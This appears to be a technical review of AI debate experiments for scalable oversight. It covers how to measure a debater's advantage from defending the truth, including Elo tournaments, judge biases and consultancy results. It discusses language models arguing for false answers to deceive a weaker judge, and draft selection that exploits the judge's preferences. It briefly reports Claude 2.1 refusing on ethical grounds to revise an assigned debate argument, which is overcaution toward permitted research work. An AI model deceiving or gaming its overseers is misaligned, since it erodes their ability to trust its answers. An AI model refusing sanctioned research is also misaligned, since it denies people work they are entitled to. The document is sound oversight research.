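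The name of a tag can affect the evidence models cite. Kenton and colleagues found that models asked for a "quote" often looked for something a character had said, and found nothing to cite in articles without characters. The researchers changed the word to "passage".

### Debaters that concede

Models that have learned to be honest often concede when assigned to defend a false answer, and Khan and colleagues found that they did so even when the prompt told them not to. A debater might admit that its opponent was right or point out the mistake in its own solution. Debaters conceded much less often when they were defending the true answer.

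For example, suppose that the dishonest debater concedes in 30% of debates and that each side wins half of the rest. The honest debater then wins 65% of debates (30% + 35%), an advantage of 108 rating points, despite having no advantage in the debates where both sides kept arguing.

The 65% would be a misleading forecast for harder questions, because a mistaken model may concede when it has the true answer, and a model trying to deceive the judge may never concede.

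Khan and colleagues tried to prevent concessions by choosing questions about long stories. These stories contain passages that seem to support either answer, especially when the wrong one is tempting, so the dishonest debater has evidence to cite. Exam questions are less suitable because it can be very hard to write a convincing proof of a wrong answer. They tried changing the prompt to stop concessions on sets such as MMLU, but this failed.

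Prompts did help with the stories. The researchers told debaters not to concede and had them confirm their assigned answer before starting. Consultants had to repeat in their private notes which side they were on. When a debater revised a draft, a critic might demand evidence that did not exist for the false answer. The researchers therefore told critics to help the debater defend its side, without quotations if necessary, and told debaters they could ignore criticism that would weaken their case. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument, and in those cases the researchers used its original draft.

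A more thorough remedy would be to use models trained to follow instructions but without the training that makes them reluctant to defend falsehoods. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both recommend trying these "helpful-only" models. Khan et al. also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo for debate, but it could not produce convincing debates or follow complicated prompts.

Until such debaters are available, a study can count the concessions on each side and report the honest win rate with and without the conceded debates. In the example above, the two figures are 65% and 50%. Leaving out the conceded debates probably overcorrects, because models are likely to concede when a falsehood is hardest to defend, so the remaining debates are easier for the dishonest side. A debater that never conceded would probably produce an honest win rate between the two figures.

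### Separating the truth from the debater's own view

A debater can also argue less effectively for an answer it disagrees with, which counting concessions would miss. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to measure this effect using questions with no agreed right answer, so that truth could not be the cause.

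Their 145 questions came from an initial set of 300, with 250 moral dilemmas from two existing collections and 50 contested opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, and counted each model's most frequent answer as its prior view. They discarded every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed.

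Consistent answers are only a rough sign of belief, and Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak. But it does establish what each model would say when nobody has assigned it a side. Letting a model choose its side in a debate would not have established this, because models often chose to defend the view opposite to their own when told that the judge had a personality likely to favour it. They rarely switched without this information.

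In the main debates, every model faced every other model on all 145 questions, and each defended both positions. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with about 200 words per turn. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model. It read every debate in both possible orders and gave 24 verdicts on each question.

The researchers treated each model as two players, one defending the model's own view and the other defending the opposite. They fitted a separate Elo rating to each player, as one would for true and false answers. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view. The same was true when the debaters took turns. Consultants also won more often when they argued for their own view.

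The gap varied between models and did not simply follow their overall strength. In the debates with turns, it was fairly small for o3, the strongest debater, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weakest, but much larger for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as strong as o3 when each defended its own view. Its overall rating was lower (6, compared with 108 for o3) mostly because it fell behind when it had to argue against its view. The significance tests that Carro and colleagues describe for the debates compare models with each other, so they don't show how certain the gap is for any one model.

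Carro and colleagues take the result as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. However, the judge's own opinions could also explain it. On an average question in the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same position in 84.5% of its verdicts, regardless of which model defended it. A judge that decided each question's 24 verdicts by coin toss would average about 58%. The researchers did not measure the judge's opinions beforehand, but they conclude that those opinions probably had a substantial influence.

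If the debaters and the judge mostly share the same views, a model defending its own view is usually also defending the judge's. One of the dilemmas asks whether a judge in court should accept a bribe to free a defendant, and few models would want to argue for the bribe or find the case for it convincing. Swapping assignments so that each model argues both positions equally often doesn't solve this problem, because the position that matches the model's own view is still the one the judge prefers.

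The written arguments also cast doubt on the idea that models argue worse against their own view. GPT-5-chat compared the arguments in pairs without knowing which position the debater agreed with, and more often rated the argument against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may argue more elaborately for positions they disagree with, as people sometimes do when lying, but are unsure whether the comparison applies to AI. The debate judge may also have rejected good arguments because it disagreed with their conclusions.

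Whatever its cause, such an effect could be mistaken for an advantage of truth when models know most of the answers, because the honest debater is then usually defending the model's own view. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the honest debater did so on 88% of the questions with a source text.

Suppose truth has no effect on who wins, but a model gains 100 rating points over an equal opponent by defending its own view. The honest side then wins 64% of debates on the 88% of questions that the model gets right, and 36% on the rest. Its overall win rate is about 61%, which looks like a 75-point advantage for truth. On the questions that the model gets wrong, where supervision is most useful, the judge would usually side with the false answer.

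An experimenter can look for this in self-play by asking the model each question directly and splitting the debates according to whether it was right. If the effects of truth and of the model's own view add up on the rating scale, then:

advantage when the model is right = truth effect + own-view effect

advantage when the model is wrong = truth effect − own-view effect

For example, if the honest side wins 75% of debates in the first group and 55% in the second, the advantages are 191 and 35 points. The truth effect is their average, 113 points, and the own-view effect is half their difference, 78 points.

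However, this split can mislead because the questions a model gets wrong also tend to be harder for the judge. That could produce the same difference even if the model argued equally well for both answers. A fair test would compare questions of similar difficulty for the judge and include enough questions that the model gets wrong.

### Order, length and preference for related models

The remaining differences are in how the debate is presented to the judge. Language models often favour an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues found that this bias was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo, their weakest judge, and weaker in GPT-4-Turbo. When swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, its confidence was usually lower, but in about a quarter of these cases it was above 98% in both orders.

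To cancel the bias, they showed each debate to the judge twice, swapping the debaters' labels and order the second time. They could reuse the same arguments because the prompts did not mention the debaters' names or answer letters. For interactive debates with human judges, which did use names and letters, they randomised the order instead.

Kenton and colleagues also tried both orders but found no significant change in average accuracy. A footnote in their paper explains much of the apparent disagreement. They learned from private communication that the true answer always came first in Khan's single-order runs, whereas they randomised its position in their own. A preference for the first answer therefore raises the honest win rate in Khan's runs, but in Kenton's it helps the honest and dishonest sides about equally often.

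Suppose a judge picks the first answer automatically in 20% of debates and sides with the honest debater in 70% of the others.

| Order of the answers | Honest win rate | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answer always first | 76% | 200 |
| Random order, or both orders | 66% | 115 |
| Same judge without the bias | 70% | 147 |

Putting the truth first would inflate the measured advantage, and randomising the order would make it somewhat too small. Khan and colleagues' main results with model judges average both orders, so the footnote does not mean that their 76% comes from putting the truth first. Kenton and colleagues conclude that randomising is sufficient. This is reasonable for an average over many questions, and it requires half as many judgements as using both orders. Showing the same transcript in both orders also reveals which verdicts depend on position.

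When debaters take turns, the second debater speaks last, so the first can't reply to the second's final argument. Carro and colleagues found that the second debater won significantly more often than expected in five of their six pairings. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between debates where debaters took turns and debates where they argued simultaneously. These findings are compatible because an advantage for the second debater barely affects average accuracy when the true and false sides go second equally often.

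Carro and colleagues' design may also have exaggerated the second speaker's advantage. In their turn-based debates, the first speaker read a description of a judge who disagreed with it and then chose a position, often switching to the described judge's view. The opponent received the other position. However, the actual judge was told to be objective and did not play the character. The first speaker may therefore have ended up with the less convincing position more often, which would have helped the second speaker regardless of speaking order.

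Length can matter as much as order. Khan and colleagues held a tournament on 291 questions in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, making six players. The ratings rose with the number of words. In earlier tests, arguments rewritten after criticism had won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the criticism had improved the arguments or only lengthened them.

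They asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments with fewer than 70 or more than 150. The software requested three candidates for every draft it needed. If too few met the limits, it used rejected ones to make up the number, shortening any that were too long. Asking for a certain length would not have been enough, because Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded its target by 70 words. Kenton and colleagues asked for at most 150 words per turn in their prompts.

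The judge's preference for longer texts distorts the honest advantage when one side writes more than the other. It will inflate the advantage if the true answer is easier to support at length, and hide it if the false answer needs a longer explanation. Equal length limits reduce this effect but don't remove it, since one side could still average 80 words and the other 140. Researchers can check for it by comparing the average lengths of the two sides and calculating the honest win rate among debates in which both sides wrote nearly the same amount.

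A judge may also prefer arguments from its own model family. In self-play, this favours neither answer because the same model argues both sides. In cross-play, it can make a related debater appear stronger. Kenton and colleagues' Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general abilities would suggest, and they speculated that family preference was the reason. Khan and colleagues compared three judges and found that the rankings varied somewhat between them, but saw no clear sign that judges favoured their own families.

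Their best-of-N procedure could produce a similar bias, because GPT-4-Turbo selected the drafts and was also the main judge. Claude 2.1 debaters that relied on this selection ranked lower with the other two judges, probably because those judges had different preferences. If every debater argues both true and false answers against the same opponents, such preferences mostly affect its overall rating and largely cancel out when its results on the two sides are compared. They matter more when researchers use the overall rating to measure skill, since a debater may have earned part of it by matching the judge's preferences.

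## Running a tournament and rating the true and false sides separately

Self-play, in which a debater argues against a copy of itself, directly measures the debater's honest advantage, or how much more often it wins when defending the true answer. It cannot show which of two debaters is stronger. To find out whether the advantage grows with strength, researchers need to measure both on a common scale. They run a tournament in which different debaters meet, each defending true answers in some debates and false answers in others, and fit two Elo ratings to each debater's results, one for the true side and one for the false side.

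### The Elo formula

The conversion from win rates to rating points also works in reverse. If debaters P and Q have ratings E_P and E_Q, then

expected win rate of P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_Q − E_P) / 400))

If P leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, P should win 1 / (1 + 0.56), or about 64%, of the debates.

Kenton and colleagues divide rating differences by 500 instead of 400 in the July 2024 version of their paper, so a 100-point lead means a win rate of 61%. Multiplying their ratings by 0.8 converts them to the 400 scale. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every rating leaves the differences unchanged. Khan and colleagues set the rating of plain Claude 2.1 to zero and measured the other debaters relative to it.

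Chess federations update ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected win rate)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that with the formula above, this rule approximates maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, by processing one game at a time. The ratings can take a long time to converge. Szczecinski found that in six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, the vast majority of teams' ratings had not. Debaters in a tournament don't improve or tire between matches, so researchers don't need to process the results in order and instead fit the ratings to all of them together.

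The formula assumes that leads add up. If P leads Q by 60 points and Q leads R by 30, then P should lead R by 90. We can check this with three matches from Khan and colleagues' tournament. Claude 2.1 with the best of four drafts won 58.7% of its debates against a version that revised its drafts after criticism, a lead of 61 points. The revising version won 54.4% against plain Claude 2.1, a lead of 31 points. Together these make a lead of 92 points, which predicts that the best-of-four version wins 62.9% of its debates against plain Claude 2.1. It won 59.9%, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

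### Choosing the matches

In a full round-robin, every debater meets every other. This is feasible for a small field, such as the four models (six pairs) that Carro and colleagues tested in 2025. Khan and colleagues had 20 debaters, built from four language models with different numbers of drafts and critiques, so a round-robin would have taken 190 matches. Each match would have covered 291 questions, with each question debated twice so that the debaters could swap answers, for a total of 110,580 debates.

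They used a Swiss tournament instead, a format common in chess:

1. Rank the debaters by a rough estimate of their strength. Khan and colleagues took theirs from small preliminary tournaments.
2. Pair each debater with the nearest one in the ranking that it has not met. If the number is odd, one debater sits out the round.
3. Let each pair debate every question twice, swapping the true and false answers.
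4. Give a point to the debater that wins more debates over both assignments.
5. Rank the debaters by points and pair them again.

A Swiss tournament usually runs for the base-2 logarithm of the number of debaters, rounded up. For 20 debaters, that is five rounds of ten matches. Khan and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth was not worth running. They ran 40 matches, or 23,280 debates, about a fifth of what a round-robin would have needed. The reduction is larger with more debaters, because the number of matches in a round-robin grows with the square of the number of debaters, while in a Swiss tournament it grows only slightly faster than in proportion to that number.

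Pairing debaters of similar strength also makes each match more informative. If one debater wins nearly every time, the result doesn't show whether it is 500 points ahead or 800. However, if only close rivals met, the estimated gap between the strongest and weakest debaters would depend on adding up many small differences. Khan and colleagues' schedule included some lopsided matches, which compare distant debaters more directly. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo with the best of eight drafts won its first two matches, both against other versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, but won only 18.1% of its third-round debates against GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 32 drafts.

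An answer key becomes necessary only when the researchers want to separate the true side from the false one.

### Treating each debater as two players

For the separate ratings, researchers enter every debater as two players. One defends true answers and has the correct rating. The other defends false answers and has the incorrect rating. Every debate is then a game between one debater's true side and another's false side, and the Elo formula becomes

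honest win rate of P against Q = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q's incorrect rating − P's correct rating) / 400))

The honest advantage of P is its correct rating minus its incorrect rating.

Each match produces two numbers, the honest win rate when P has the true answers and the honest win rate when Q has them. Khan and colleagues fitted 40 ratings to the 80 win rates from their 40 matches. Kenton and colleagues likewise treated each of their five debaters as two players, one for the true side and one for the false. Repeating the procedure requires storing both win rates for every match. Khan and colleagues' published results table averages them, so readers can use it to refit the aggregate ratings but not the separate ones.

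Suppose that three invented debaters have these ratings:

| Debater | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Honest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Q | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| R | 60 | 0 | 60 |

P is the strongest debater on both sides and gains the most from having the true answer. When P defends the truth against Q, its lead is 250 − 20 = 230 points, which the formula converts to an honest win rate of 79%. The same calculation applies to the other pairings.

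| Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Lead of the honest debater | Honest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 230 | 79% |
| P | R | 250 | 81% |
| Q | P | 100 | 64% |
| Q | R | 150 | 70% |
| R | P | 10 | 51% |
| R | Q | 40 | 56% |

The ratings also predict the results when a debater faces a copy of itself. The honest side's rating lead is then that debater's honest advantage, so the honest side should win 76% of debates between two copies of P, 68% between two copies of Q and 59% between two copies of R.

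R wins only 51% of its debates against P when arguing for the true answer, even though its rating is 60 points higher on the true side than on the false side. This is because P is much better than R at defending false answers.

Aggregate ratings for the same three debaters would lie closer together than the midpoints of their separate ratings. P's midpoint is 150 and Q's is 85, a gap of 65 points. But P wins 79% of its debates against Q when it argues for the true answer and 36% when it argues for the false one, and the average of 57.5% corresponds to a lead of only 52 points. Averaging win rates from both sides pulls the result towards 50%, especially when arguing the true side affects the outcome more. A plot of honest advantage against aggregate rating therefore has a slightly compressed horizontal axis.

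### Why two debaters are not enough

In a real tournament, researchers have to infer the ratings from the win rates, and two debaters don't provide enough information to do this. In the matches between P and Q, P leads by 230 points when P has the true answers, and Q leads by 100 when Q has them. These leads add up to 330, which is the sum of the two honest advantages, 200 and 130, but the results don't show how to divide that total between the two debaters.

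For example, these two sets of ratings predict exactly the same win rates between P and Q:

| | P's correct and incorrect ratings | Q's correct and incorrect ratings | Honest advantages of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 250 and 50 | 150 and 20 | 200 and 130 |
| Alternative ratings | 250 and 150 | 250 and 20 | 100 and 230 |

In the alternative, Q gains more from arguing the true side than P does. The earlier cross-play example avoided this problem by assuming that both debaters gain equally, which would give 165 points each here. Sports rankings often make a similar assumption by giving every team the same home-field advantage. But a debate tournament is meant to find out whether stronger debaters gain more, and assuming equal gains rules out that possibility from the start.

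A third debater removes the ambiguity because it can face both false sides. When R has the true answers, it leads Q's false side by 40 points and P's false side by only 10. P must therefore be 30 points better than Q at defending false answers. P's true side leads Q's false side by 230 points, so it leads P's own false side by 230 − 30, or 200. In general,

advantage of P = (lead of P over Q) + (lead of R over P) − (lead of R over Q)

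where the first-named debater always has the true answer. The same steps give 100 + 40 − 10 = 130 for Q and 10 + 150 − 100 = 60 for R.

With R's incorrect rating set to zero, the win rates determine the other five ratings. P leads R's false side by 250 points and Q leads it by 150, so their correct ratings are 250 and 150. Q leads P's false side by 100, so P's incorrect rating is 50. P leads Q's false side by 230, so Q's incorrect rating is 20. R leads P's false side by 10, so R's correct rating is 60. These calculations use five of the six win rates, which leaves the sixth, from R arguing the true side against Q, as a check. The ratings predict that R leads by 40 points, which matches the observed lead.

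Adding debaters doesn't guarantee a solution, because it also matters who meets whom. Suppose P meets Q, Q meets R, R meets S and S meets P. Raising the advantages of P and R by 100 points and lowering those of Q and S by 100 points would leave every predicted win rate the same. The schedule has to contain a closed loop with an odd number of debaters, most simply three that have all met each other, and every other debater must connect to that loop through a series of matches. Khan and colleagues' schedule meets this condition. Three versions of GPT-4-Turbo, using the best of 8, 16 and 32 drafts, all met each other, and so did the three versions of Claude 2.1 in the check above. The Swiss rules don't guarantee that a schedule will meet the condition, so researchers should inspect it before fitting the ratings.

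Self-play also determines the advantages. If P wins 76% of debates against a copy of itself when it argues for the true answer, its advantage is 200 points, which leaves 130 for Q. But self-play results used in the fit can't also be used to test it.

### Fitting ratings to noisy results

Measured win rates are never perfectly consistent with one another. Even rounding the six percentages in the example to whole numbers causes a small conflict. Calculating through R's true side gives P an advantage of 195 points, while calculating through Q's true side gives 205. The conflicts are larger with real results, so researchers look for the set of ratings that best fits all the win rates.

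To fit the ratings, a computer starts them all at zero, calculates the expected honest win rate for each pairing, and adds up how far these rates are from the observed ones. It then adjusts the ratings to reduce this total and repeats the process until no change lowers it further. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both used BFGS, a standard routine for this kind of problem, but measured the distance between expected and observed win rates differently.

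Khan and colleagues minimised the squared error:

total error = sum of (expected win rate − observed win rate)²

Kenton and colleagues minimised the negative log-likelihood:

total error = − sum of (observed win rate × log of expected win rate)

The second sum includes the win rates of both debaters in each pairing. Minimising this sum gives the ratings that make the observed results most probable.

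Squared error and likelihood differ most in one-sided pairings. Suppose the ratings predict 59% where the honest side actually won 50%, and 99% where it won 90%. Both predictions are off by 9 percentage points, so they add the same squared error, but the second is almost nine times as bad when measured by likelihood. A 99% favourite should lose about one debate in a hundred, so losing ten is very unlikely. A 59% favourite winning only 50 in a hundred is not very surprising.

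The two methods also suit different amounts of data. Every win rate in Khan and colleagues' tournament came from the same 291 questions, so it was reasonable to weight the win rates equally. Kenton and colleagues sampled 512 debates for their ratings, each with only one round of arguments. If these were spread evenly over the ten pairs of debaters, each pair had about 51 debates, or about 26 with each assignment. Kenton and colleagues explain in a footnote that they preferred the likelihood because it handled low numbers of games better. If some pairs have debated more often than others, each term in the sum should also be multiplied by the number of debates it is based on. The printed formula uses only win rates, so it gives every pairing equal weight.

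Small samples can also produce infinite ratings. If a debater wins every one of its debates for true answers, the likelihood keeps rising as its correct rating rises, so no finite rating fits best. When rating chatbots, Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, avoid this by adding a small penalty for large ratings.

The choice of rating method matters less when there is plenty of data. Khan and colleagues also rated their debaters with TrueSkill, a Bayesian rating system, and the ranking did not change. For each judge, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was at least 0.989. However, this comparison covered overall persuasiveness, and the methods could still differ on the gap between a debater's ratings on the true and false sides.

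### How precise the ratings are

To see how much the ratings depend on chance, researchers use the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the tournament with new questions:

1. Draw 291 questions at random from the original 291, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate every win rate from the debates on the drawn questions.
3. Fit all the ratings again.
4. Subtract each debater's incorrect rating from its correct rating.
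5. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Khan and colleagues repeated their bootstrap 1,000 times and Kenton and colleagues 500 times. Resampling whole questions is safer than resampling individual debates, because an unusually easy question can affect every match in the tournament. The difference between a debater's two ratings should be calculated within each repetition, because errors in the two ratings may be related and separate error bars don't show this.

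A formula gives a good idea of the error in advance. For an honest win rate w measured on n questions,

95% margin in points ≈ 1.96 × 174 / √(n × w × (1 − w))

At a win rate of 76% on 291 questions, the margin of error is about 47 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about 153 to 247 points when the measured advantage is 200. That range corresponds to win rates of roughly 71% to 81%. For the same number of questions, the margin grows from 40 points at a win rate of 50% to 92 points at 95%, which is another reason to avoid one-sided matches. With only 26 debates and a win rate of 76%, the margin would exceed 150 points.

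Comparing two debaters is even harder. If self-play on 291 questions gave 76% for P and 68% for Q, the difference between their advantages would be 70 points, with a margin of about 64 if the two results are treated as independent. That would barely be enough to show that P gains more from arguing the true side. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing the margin for P alone to 20 points would take about 1,600 questions.

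Cross-play also measures the advantage less efficiently than self-play. Each advantage estimated from the three-debater tournament combines six win rates, each with its own error. With 291 questions per win rate, the tournament takes 1,746 debates and gives a margin of error of about 54 points. Three self-play runs would take 873 debates and give margins of 41 to 47 points. The tournament's main benefit is that it measures strength on the same scale as the advantage, and it also produces predictions that self-play can test.

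### Testing the ratings with self-play

Ratings fitted only to cross-play can be used to predict self-play results. If P's honest side wins close to the predicted 76% of debates against a copy, this supports the assumption that each debater needs only one correct and one incorrect rating. If it wins only 65%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 108 points instead of 200, something about debating a copy has probably changed the contest. For example, both copies may overlook the same decisive passage, so the honest one never cites it, or a debater might be unusually good at answering arguments in its own style.

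The margins limit how small a difference such a test can detect. Suppose the prediction for P comes from the three-debater tournament, which has a margin of 54 points, and the self-play run uses 400 questions, which gives a margin of 40 points. The combined margin is about 67 points, so any self-play result between 68% and 82% would be compatible with the predicted 76%. Larger tournaments give more precise predictions because each debater meets more opponents.

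Khan and colleagues ran self-play on 400 questions that they had kept out of the tournament, and used the results to see how judge accuracy rises with aggregate rating, not to check the separate ratings. Using new questions shows whether a result holds beyond the original set, but it complicates a check of the separate ratings. If the self-play results didn't match those ratings, the change of questions could be the reason. Running self-play on both sets would show whether it was.

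Chance in the tournament should also cause some mismatch. Szczecinski shows that win probabilities calculated from noisy ratings need a correction that depends on the amount of noise and on how widely the players' skills vary. In a debate tournament, the debaters with the largest fitted advantages will tend to have been lucky, and those with the smallest unlucky, so their self-play results should be somewhat closer together than the ratings predict.

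### When the judge distorts the distances

Neither the bootstrap nor a larger set of questions corrects a bias in the judge. Kargi and Salinas measured such a bias in comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers rather than debates. They had eight language models each judge about 25,000 comparisons between 55 models, of the same kind that people had already judged for those models on the public site LMArena. They then fitted Elo ratings to each judge's verdicts and compared them with the ratings based on human votes.

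The judges mostly put the models in the right order, with rank correlations with the human ratings of 0.868 to 0.976, where 1 would be identical order. The distances between models were much less accurate, with an average error of 27.5 to 63.4 points depending on the judge. All eight judges tended to rate strong models too high and weak models too low.

Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching mainly to how the fit uses the verdicts. Their judges scored both answers, but the standard method records only which answer won, so a narrow 9–8 win counts as much as an 8–2 win. When the scores were nearly equal, the judges agreed with people only 53% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 85% when the scores were far apart. Counting narrow preferences as full wins makes the judges' preferences look more decisive than people's.

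This matters more for the honest advantage than for a ranking, because the advantage is a difference between ratings. Suppose a model judge stretches the scale for P, Q and R by 30% compared with human judges. The order of the debaters stays the same, but P's advantage rises from 200 points to 260, and its predicted honest win rate in self-play rises from 76% to 82%. The difference between the advantages of P and R grows from 140 points to 182. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the truth helps more than it would with human judges, or that its value rises faster with debater strength. If the stretching were stronger at the top of the scale than at the bottom, it could create an upward trend where none exists. The bootstrap would not reveal this bias, because it appears in every resample.

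Debates offer some direct evidence that rating gaps don't carry over from model judges to people. On a scale based on three model judges, Khan and colleagues placed one version of GPT-4-Turbo 62 points above a version of Claude 2.1, which was in turn 139 points above a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. When people judged, the two weaker debaters had very similar results despite that 139-point gap, and both did significantly worse than GPT-4-Turbo. The experiments used different questions, which may explain part of the change, but Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

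Kargi and Salinas reduced the distortion by replacing each win or loss with a probability. They used human votes on other models to learn how often people agree with a judge at each score difference, so a narrow preference might count as 0.55 of a win and a clear one as 0.9. The average error across the eight judges fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points, and the rankings hardly changed. Researchers could do the same with debates by recording the judge's probability for each answer and calibrating it on a sample of transcripts that people have also judged. This may not work as well for debates, because a judge can be confidently wrong after reading a persuasive argument for a false answer.

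The correction is needed only when the model judge stands in for people or another judge, not when developers intend to train debaters on that same model's verdicts.

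## Testing whether the advantage grows with debater strength

With two ratings for each debater, researchers can test whether stronger debaters gain more from having the true answer. The advantage could grow or shrink, because a stronger debater can build a more convincing case for a false answer, but a stronger opponent is also better at finding the flaw in it. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. The honest advantage grows only if debaters' ability to find flaws improves faster than their ability to defend false answers.

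### The standard test

Khan and colleagues introduced the usual test, and Kenton and colleagues followed a similar procedure in 2024. Both groups drew two plots from their tournament ratings:

1. The honest advantage against the aggregate rating, with one point for each debater.
2. The judge's accuracy in self-play against the same aggregate rating.

If both plots rise, a developer could make the judge more accurate by training debaters simply to win, which requires no answer key. If the plots are flat, this training doesn't make the judge more accurate, and if they fall, it makes the judge less accurate.

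### Twenty debaters from four models

Khan and colleagues tested 20 debaters, all since surpassed by newer models: seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. Some wrote up to 32 drafts, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive. Others revised their arguments after criticism. For each revision, a critic that could read the story wrote 2 to 16 critiques, and the debater received the one that GPT-4-Turbo rated most helpful. A few debaters did both. GPT-4-Turbo could not read the story when it picked drafts, so this selection imitates training a debater against the judge's preferences.

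With GPT-4-Turbo judging the tournament's 291 questions, the models had higher ratings when they defended true answers, and the gap was larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings. When models debated copies of themselves on 400 other questions, judge accuracy also rose with the debater's aggregate rating, reaching about 76% when GPT-4-Turbo debated using the best of 16 drafts. The accuracy trend also appeared with two other judges. Khan and colleagues call the result "weak evidence" that debate produces truthful information when the debaters play as well as possible.

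Their published match results show where the differences in strength came from. The win rates below average over both assignments.

| First debater | Second debater | First debater's win rate | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 77.4% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1, best of 16 | Claude 2.1, best of 4 | 55.6% | 39 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 | 53.4% | 24 |
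| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 8 | 50.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | 50.5% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques | GPT-4-Turbo, one draft | 50.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one draft | Claude 2.1, one draft | 58.2% | 57 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Claude 2.1, best of 16 | 53.5% | 24 |
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 86.5% | 323 |

Choosing among drafts helped GPT-3.5-Turbo a great deal and GPT-4-Turbo much less. Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo's skill levelled off beyond 16 drafts. They suspect that the higher sampling temperature for 32 drafts made the arguments too varied. But the versions with 8, 16 and 32 drafts all scored within one percentage point of even against each other, so most of the gain may have come by the eighth draft. Critiques added almost nothing for GPT-4-Turbo.

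Adding up leads across matches gives each debater a rough rating. With Claude 2.1 with one draft set at zero, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts is at about 140, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with one draft is near −280. All 14 versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 fall within the top 140 points of this range. The other two thirds of the horizontal axis cover almost only versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Within each model family, stronger debaters used more quotations that the checking tool could verify, while weaker ones more often invented or repeated quotations. This suggests that the advantage grows because the story usually contains better evidence for the true answer, and stronger debaters are better at finding and quoting it.

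The rise also depended on which model picked the drafts. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base to select them instead of GPT-4-Turbo, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, and its accuracy correlated less with debater strength. They did not run a new tournament for these debaters, so the comparison relies on the old ratings. The result still suggests that some of the original gain came from matching arguments to the judge's preferences.

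### Why stronger consultants made the judge less accurate

Khan and colleagues used the same methods to strengthen consultants and found the opposite pattern. With more drafts to choose from, consultants improved more at defending false answers than at defending true ones, and the judge became less accurate. With the best of 16 drafts, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 54% of the time in consultancy and 76% in debate.

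Their explanation is that models trained with human feedback already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones. Selecting the most persuasive draft can therefore help the false side more, because it lets the model try deceptive approaches.

A limit built into the accuracy formula also contributes. Accuracy in consultancy depends on the difference between the consultant's win rates with true and false answers. Since neither can exceed 100%,

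judge accuracy ≤ 150% − consultant's average win rate

when that average is above 50%. If consultants win 90% of the time overall, accuracy cannot exceed 60%, even if they win every time they have the true answer. An accuracy of 54% would then mean win rates of 94% with true answers and 86% with false ones. Once a consultant almost always wins with true answers, it can only win more often by deceiving the judge more often. Debate has no such limit, because a model that debates a copy of itself always wins exactly half the time.

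Khan and colleagues also included an extra point, at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy, when fitting their lines for consultancy. The point is correct by definition, not measured, and it can make the downward trend look steeper than the measurements alone would.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested consultants with a judge that was less likely to agree with them. They note that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Their own judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before training, so they fine-tuned it on earlier verdicts, mostly to make its confidence match its accuracy. The best-trained consultant then won about half the time. With this judge, they found no relationship between a consultant's skill and the judge's accuracy.

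Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate in both experiments, but stronger consultants made the judge less accurate only when it was inclined to believe them. The contrast between debate and consultancy is therefore smaller than Khan and colleagues' results suggest.

### Questions with and without a source text

Kenton and colleagues ran a smaller rating study on a wider range of questions. Their five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 using the best of four drafts. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged the 512 debates, which consisted only of opening arguments and were split equally among the question sets.

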